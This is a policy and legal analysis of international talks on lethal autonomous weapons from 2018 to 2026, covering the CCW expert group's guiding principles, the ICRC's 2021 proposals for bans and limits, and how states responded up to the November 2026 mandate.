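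Knut Dörmann, then head of the ICRC's Legal Division, had explained some of the difficulties of reviewing weapons to the group in August 2018. A state has to decide whether a change to an existing weapon calls for a new review, which criteria to apply and how to find enough expertise. Uncertainty about how the weapon will behave also makes testing difficult. States publish few reviews, so outsiders can rarely judge how well they handle these problems.

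In September 2019 the French and German foreign ministers and others endorsed a declaration with the eleven principles attached. They did so through the Alliance for Multilateralism, a group of states that France and Germany promoted. Moyes observed that this allowed the two countries to say they had delivered a political declaration, the option they had backed, although the principles were the same.

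### The "normative and operational framework"

The declaration also called on states to help develop a "normative and operational framework" for these weapons. The expert group's 2019 report used the same phrase to describe what its future recommendations should cover. Bruun, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, quotes the report's wording as "clarification, consideration [and development]" of aspects of this framework. Diplomats put square brackets around words they have not agreed on, so the brackets suggest that some delegations resisted developing anything new. In 2020 the chair asked states for recommendations, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) quotes that request with "and development" unbracketed.

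The phrase is vague enough to cover all four options. A norm can be a treaty rule or an expectation with no legal force, and "operational" can refer to anything from rules of engagement to operator training. States could clarify the framework if they thought existing law was sufficient, or develop it if they wanted a treaty.

In 2020, delegations used the phrase "normative and operational framework" both to oppose binding rules and to support them. Australia, India, Israel, Britain and the United States argued that a binding instrument would be counterproductive and that the group should aim for a normative and operational framework instead. Chile listed elements on which to base the framework, including the need for legally binding rules. The phrase kept everyone in the talks, but it gave the ICRC no assurance that the talks would produce the limits it wanted.

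### A foundation or a placeholder

The United States published its commentary on 1 September 2020. The commentary called the principles "a foundation for the GGE's future work" and a cohesive framework in which each principle reinforces the others. For the first five, (a) to (e), it proposed conclusions or good practices for the group to adopt. Under (e), for example, it proposed that legal advisers join a weapons programme early and review the weapon again if it was modified or a new use was found for it.

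Moyes was much more critical of the principles. No state had argued that IHL did not apply to autonomous weapons, so Moyes saw little point in affirming (a). Principle (a) also left out human rights law, which governs many uses of weapons outside armed conflict. Moyes found that (e) added nothing and that (f) could apply to any weapon. On (j)'s worry about peaceful technology, Moyes noted that the ban on blinding lasers had not held back civilian lasers.

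The most useful disagreement between the two papers is over accountability. Under (b), the United States proposed that states affirm that they remain responsible for what their forces do with these weapons, and that using a machine excuses nobody. It also proposed they affirm that unintended harm to civilians from accidents or malfunctions "is not a violation of IHL as such". Moyes's concern about (d) was that a commander might be formally accountable for a system with so much freedom of action that the commander was not reasonably responsible for the outcome. If such a system malfunctioned and killed civilians, then under the American conclusion there could be no violation for which to hold anyone accountable, unless someone had been at fault in using it. With its demand for predictability, the ICRC addresses this problem earlier, by asking whether the commander knew enough to use the weapon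 at all.

They also disagreed about principle (h), on using technology to uphold compliance with IHL. Moyes attributed it mainly to the United States and objected that people can always comply by choosing not to attack. The objection only partly applies to the American commentary, which also refers to reducing civilian casualties that occur even when everyone has obeyed the law. Moyes accepted that new technology might reduce risks compared with existing weapons, but (h) contains no such comparison.

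On the ICRC's central question, Moyes's criticism is more convincing than the American praise, because the United States could accept every principle and still reject a requirement for human control. But the principles had some value, since they gave states common headings under which to write down their positions. Even Article 36 (2020) found the resulting commentaries a useful start on the detailed proposals it wanted.

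### The commentaries and the chair's paper of 2020

The pandemic prevented Jānis Kārkliņš, a Latvian ambassador who chaired the group for the first part of 2020, from holding the June session, so he asked for written commentaries on putting the principles into practice at national level. Bruun counts 23 commentaries and working papers from 26 states, the Non-Aligned Movement and civil society organisations.

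Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes the ICRC among the contributors. Its commentary dates from July 2020. In its 2019 statements the ICRC had already asked for more than four of the principles provide:

- On (a), it wanted states to agree on how the rules of IHL apply to these weapons, as well as that they apply.
- On (b), it wanted combatants to keep making the legal judgements while the weapon operates, so that responsibility would involve more than answering for the result.
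- On (c), it wanted practical criteria for human control over the critical functions.
- On (e), it wanted states to be more open about their reviews, and to agree on limits as well.

Kārkliņš drew six points of agreement from the contributions in a paper that he issued before the September session:

- IHL applies to these weapons.
- The principles are relevant throughout a weapon's life cycle.
- States need to do more work on the type and extent of human involvement or control.
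- They need national measures to ensure lawful use.
- Their legal reviews must pay attention to what is distinctive about the technology.
- The CCW remains the appropriate framework.

The point about human involvement or control was a question the ICRC had been asking since 2017. States now agreed that it needed an answer but had not agreed on one. Human Rights Watch (2020) reminded delegates that the paper linked this work to ethical concerns as well as to the law, and said the principles were not enough to fulfil the group's mandate.

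Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski returned as chair for the September session, held partly in person and partly online. According to Bruun, delegates treated human control as a means of complying with IHL that depends on context and is spread over a weapon's life cycle. This was close to the American view. But the ICRC, the United States, Brazil, France and others also suggested concrete measures, such as limits on tasks, targets, time and area, and requirements that commanders be able to supervise or deactivate a weapon. Participants agreed more on what a framework might contain than on whether any of it should be compulsory.

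States continued to disagree about almost everything that should follow from the guiding principles. Finland and France considered the principles ready for states to apply at home, while the Non-Aligned Movement wanted further work on them. Brazil and many European states spoke of human control, while Britain and the United States preferred the term "human–machine teaming". Austria, Chile and Costa Rica thought it was time to negotiate a treaty, but France, India, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States disagreed.

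Russia had submitted a commentary but did not attend the session. It had argued for postponing all work until everyone could meet in person. Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021) reports that Russia later insisted the meeting had "no official status". The dispute contributed to the last-minute postponement of that November's annual meeting of the High Contracting Parties. The chair's summary of the year's work did not appear until 19 April 2021, less than a month before the ICRC published its own specific limits.

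## The limits the ICRC proposed in 2021 and how states answered

On 12 May 2021 the ICRC asked states to adopt new binding rules on autonomous weapons. Until then it had left the legal form of any limits to them. It wanted the rules to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and to regulate the rest. Its president, Peter Maurer, announced the position to diplomats in a virtual briefing. Neither his speech nor the position paper mentions Durham.

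### Why binding rules

The ICRC (2021) wanted some new rules to clarify how IHL already constrains these weapons and others to add to it, mainly to deal with ethical concerns that IHL does not fully address. It also feared that without new rules, the way armies used the weapons would gradually erode people's existing protections. It welcomed a political declaration or technical standards as additions to a treaty.

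Maurer pointed out that states had regulated new weapons before, sometimes preventively, from exploding bullets in 1868 to blinding lasers more than a century later. He told the diplomats that the recommendations needed further work and asked for their views.

The ICRC considered the matter urgent because many remote-controlled weapons could already find and select targets by themselves. Letting them fire without a person's approval might take only a software upgrade or a change of doctrine. Some sentry guns at borders and military bases already picked out people, though as far as the ICRC knew, a person still had to authorise each use of force. Manufacturers had offered versions that did not need this authorisation.

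### The ban on unpredictable weapons

The first ban would cover weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. IHL already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. If users cannot anticipate what will trigger a strike, they cannot do either. They also cannot explain afterwards why the weapon hit a particular person or object, which makes it hard to hold anyone to account. Much of this ban would restate existing law, but the ICRC argued that a treaty would make clear which autonomous weapons count as indiscriminate.

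The ban clearly covers a drone whose software has learned to recognise army trucks from photographs and keeps adjusting its criteria in flight. If the drone destroys a fire engine, it may be impossible to explain why.

A missile that recognises warships with software that no longer changes is a harder case. If its crew fired it into a stretch of sea where they knew there were only enemy warships, they could predict what it would hit without understanding how it recognised a ship. A ban on unpredictable effects would probably allow this. But the ICRC also wrote that if a weapon's functioning is opaque, the people responsible "could not reasonably determine its lawfulness", and on that reasoning the missile would be unlawful too. This stricter reading could rule out most targeting software based on machine learning.

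### How the ban on targeting people hardened

In its ethics report of April 2018, the ICRC wrote that the combined concerns about human agency, responsibility and dignity might go as far as "perhaps precluding" autonomous weapons that target people. In November 2019 it asked states whether such weapons were acceptable. In the ICRC's joint report with SIPRI of June 2020, Boulanin and colleagues wrote that the ethical concerns appeared greater when the target was human, but noted that people could also raise them about attacks on crewed aircraft and vehicles. In May 2021 the ICRC went further and recommended a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people.

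In 2018 the ICRC's case for the ban was ethical. By 2021 it had added a legal argument about target profiles, the generalised descriptions that a weapon matches against its sensor data. Whether an attacker may lawfully shoot a person depends on what that person is doing. Civilians can take part in fighting, and soldiers can surrender or react to a wound, in so many ways that the ICRC doubted any profile could cover them all. A person's status can also change between the weapon's activation and its strike.

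A sentry gun might fire by itself at anyone who crosses a line at night. Its heat sensor may not distinguish an attacking soldier from a wounded one crawling for help. A fence and warning signs might keep civilians away, but they would not protect an enemy soldier who tries to surrender. Limits on where armies use the gun would not solve this problem, which is the best legal argument for a ban.

The legal argument still does not show that such weapons are always unlawful. The ICRC said only that it was difficult to imagine realistic combat situations in which they would not pose "a significant risk of IHL violations". States would have to accept the ethical argument, or decide that the risk was too high to leave to commanders.

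The ban would depend on what the weapon targets, so the ICRC would only regulate a weapon that recognises tanks, even though it also kills their crews. The ICRC's ethical objection to reducing a human life to sensor data seems to apply almost as well to the crews. The ICRC acknowledged that its concerns extended to any autonomous weapon that endangers people, but said they were most acute when people are the target.

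The legal argument supports this distinction better, since a tank usually remains a military objective throughout an attack. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention of 1997 also provides a precedent, as it prohibits mines that people set off but not mines designed for vehicles. The ICRC cited this treaty, but it was not an encouraging example for the expert group, because states had negotiated it outside the CCW and China, India, Russia and the United States never joined.

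### Limits on the remaining weapons

The ICRC proposed a combination of limits for all other autonomous weapons, drawn from the ways armed forces already controlled such weapons.

| Limit | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target, such as only objects that are military by nature | Their legal status is fairly stable | A warship stays a military objective, but a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry commuters by evening |
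| Duration, area and scale of use | Circumstances have less chance to change, and the user can judge a specific attack | The 20-minute radar search might pass, while the ten-hour search would probably fail |
| Situation of use, such as only where there are no civilians | Civilians may trigger a strike, or be close to something that does | The high seas far from shipping lanes would pass, and a town would not |
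| Human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch off | The user can respond when circumstances change | If a weapon mistakes buses for troop carriers, an operator can stop it after the first strike |

In the radar example, the ten-hour search meets the limit on targets, because radars are military by nature, but fails the other three limits. The limit on targets restricts attacks on vehicles more, because an army may use the same models as civilians.

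Applied literally, the limit on situations of use would forbid a defence system that shoots down rockets over a city, because civilians are present below. Yet the system protects those civilians, and it attacks only military objects, for a few seconds at a time and usually under supervision. The ICRC probably did not intend to forbid such systems, since it introduced the limit with "such as" and spoke of a combination of limits. But it did not explain how far strictness on one limit could make up for leniency on another, and it gave no figures for time or area.

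The limits would also make autonomous weapons less useful to armies. In the same paper, the ICRC listed the advantages that armies see in autonomy, including attacking when the enemy has jammed communications, closing off an area without constant monitoring, and running many weapons with few operators. A duty to supervise each weapon and be able to stop it would remove much of this advantage, so a government could accept the ICRC's reading of IHL and still not want the treaty.

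The ICRC's answer to claims of greater precision was less convincing. It argued that autonomous weapons "actually weaken precision and accuracy", because their users know less about the eventual target and about when and where the strike will happen. Users do know less, but a weapon can hit a radar accurately even if nobody chose that radar. The ICRC had a better answer to the claim that machines would comply with the law better than people do. It said the proper comparison is between people using weapons with and without choosing the specific target.

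### The answers in the 2021 sessions

In the three remaining sessions of 2021, governments that disagreed about how much to ban were drawn to combining bans with regulation. Brazil, Chile and Mexico submitted elements for a legally binding instrument that would prohibit autonomous weapons outside meaningful human control and impose duties on states that used other autonomous weapons. They held that general rules of IHL left too much unclear and that ethical concerns also called for legal rules.

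France and Germany also divided the weapons into two categories, but they proposed a much narrower ban. They wanted states to renounce lethal weapons operating completely outside a responsible chain of human command, and to regulate other weapons with autonomous functions, largely through national measures. The ban would not cover a sentry gun that fires at people by itself if an officer had deployed it and remained responsible for it. It would not cover the ten-hour radar search either. Their proposal was easier for military powers to accept, but it left out most of what the ICRC wanted to prohibit.

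On 2 December the US delegate, Josh Dorosin, told the group that the best way forward was a non-binding code of conduct, which would encourage responsible behaviour and compliance with existing law. The United States took this position because it considered existing law sufficient. Britain likewise wanted the group to collect good practice rather than write new law.

Russia saw even less need for change, maintaining that IHL applied fully to autonomous weapons and did not need to be adapted. India also doubted that the time had come for a treaty. These governments could agree with the ICRC that an indiscriminate weapon was unlawful and still reject its first proposed ban as redundant. They could not call the second redundant, because no existing rule prohibits all autonomous weapons that target people.

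Marc Pecsteen, the Belgian chair, tried to find a text that both camps could accept. His drafts included a category of weapons that states should not use and measures for the others, such as limits on targets, duration and area. The ICRC's position was therefore close to the chair's compromise, at least in structure. But the December session ended without consensus on substantive recommendations.

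### The review conference of December 2021

The review conference opened on 13 December. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* lists Russia as the first speaker after Pecsteen presented the group's report. Guatemala spoke soon afterwards for the G13, a group of mostly Latin American states that wanted to negotiate a binding instrument.

According to GGE on LAWS (2022), the conference asked the expert group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The group could take the CCW's existing protocols as an example, along with other options. The conference did not authorise negotiations, and states remained free to keep proposing a treaty or refusing one.

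The group met again on 7–11 March 2022. One ICRC statement to the group is dated 7–11 March 2021, but the group held no session that month, so the statement is almost certainly from 2022.

### What reached the draft of 2026

In 2023 the parties gave the group a more specific mandate, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands, as chair, developed these elements in a "rolling text" that it revised between sessions. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 states took that view.

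The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defined the weapons much as the ICRC did, referring to systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The agreement was provisional because the group had decided that nothing would be final until everything was final.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) compares the group's latest draft with what the ICRC still wanted.

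| Proposal of May 2021 | The draft in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban unpredictable weapons | Largely present. The draft prohibited use where people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires, and called for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability |
| Ban weapons that target people | Missing |
| Restrict targets to military objectives by nature | Missing, although the rolling text of December 2025 had contained it |
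| Other limits and human supervision | The draft required human judgement and control and listed specific measures for exercising them |

The ICRC still called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations and urged states to keep its level of detail. It proposed two insertions to supply the missing elements. One would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting military objectives by nature. The other would prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The first part of this prohibition closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty. The second part helps distinguish targeting a crewed tank from targeting people, because a tank's profile does not represent a person.

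By then the ICRC had further reasons for the ban. If armies developed anti-personnel autonomous weapons, police forces might use them too, although human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire them. The weapons might also violate the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC had added to its argument at each stage since 2018, but the draft still did not include the ban.

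The draft also lost provisions that the ICRC wanted to protect. American and Russian diplomats rewrote much of the text on the last day of the September session, in a closed meeting with the UN cameras off, according to a *Washington Post* investigation that 谭 (2026) relayed for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. Each of the two countries had brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The deleted provisions included requirements that the weapons operate predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that a person review targets identified by AI before a strike. In August the ICRC had called the requirement of predictability and reliability essential.

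According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, the chair said that the group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress, but considered it enough to start negotiations.

### The mandate of November 2026

The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations. On the third day the ICRC warned that states had to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

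Early on 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Julien Thoni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to an AFP report published by The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

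Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the wording changed during the final night. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Earlier drafts had specified a protocol. At about two in the morning, the text referred only to an "instrument", but it still provided for negotiating one "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both were gone by half past three.

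The parties had already used the word "elaborate" in December 2021, when they asked for "possible measures". They now want an instrument by a target date, which is some progress in five years. But the instrument may have no legal force, and any party can stop it from becoming a protocol.

Thoni told AFP that the work ahead should establish which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states can regulate. This keeps the ICRC's 2021 division between bans and regulation. But a list of what IHL already forbids might not include weapons that target people, which the ICRC had asked states to ban partly on ethical grounds.
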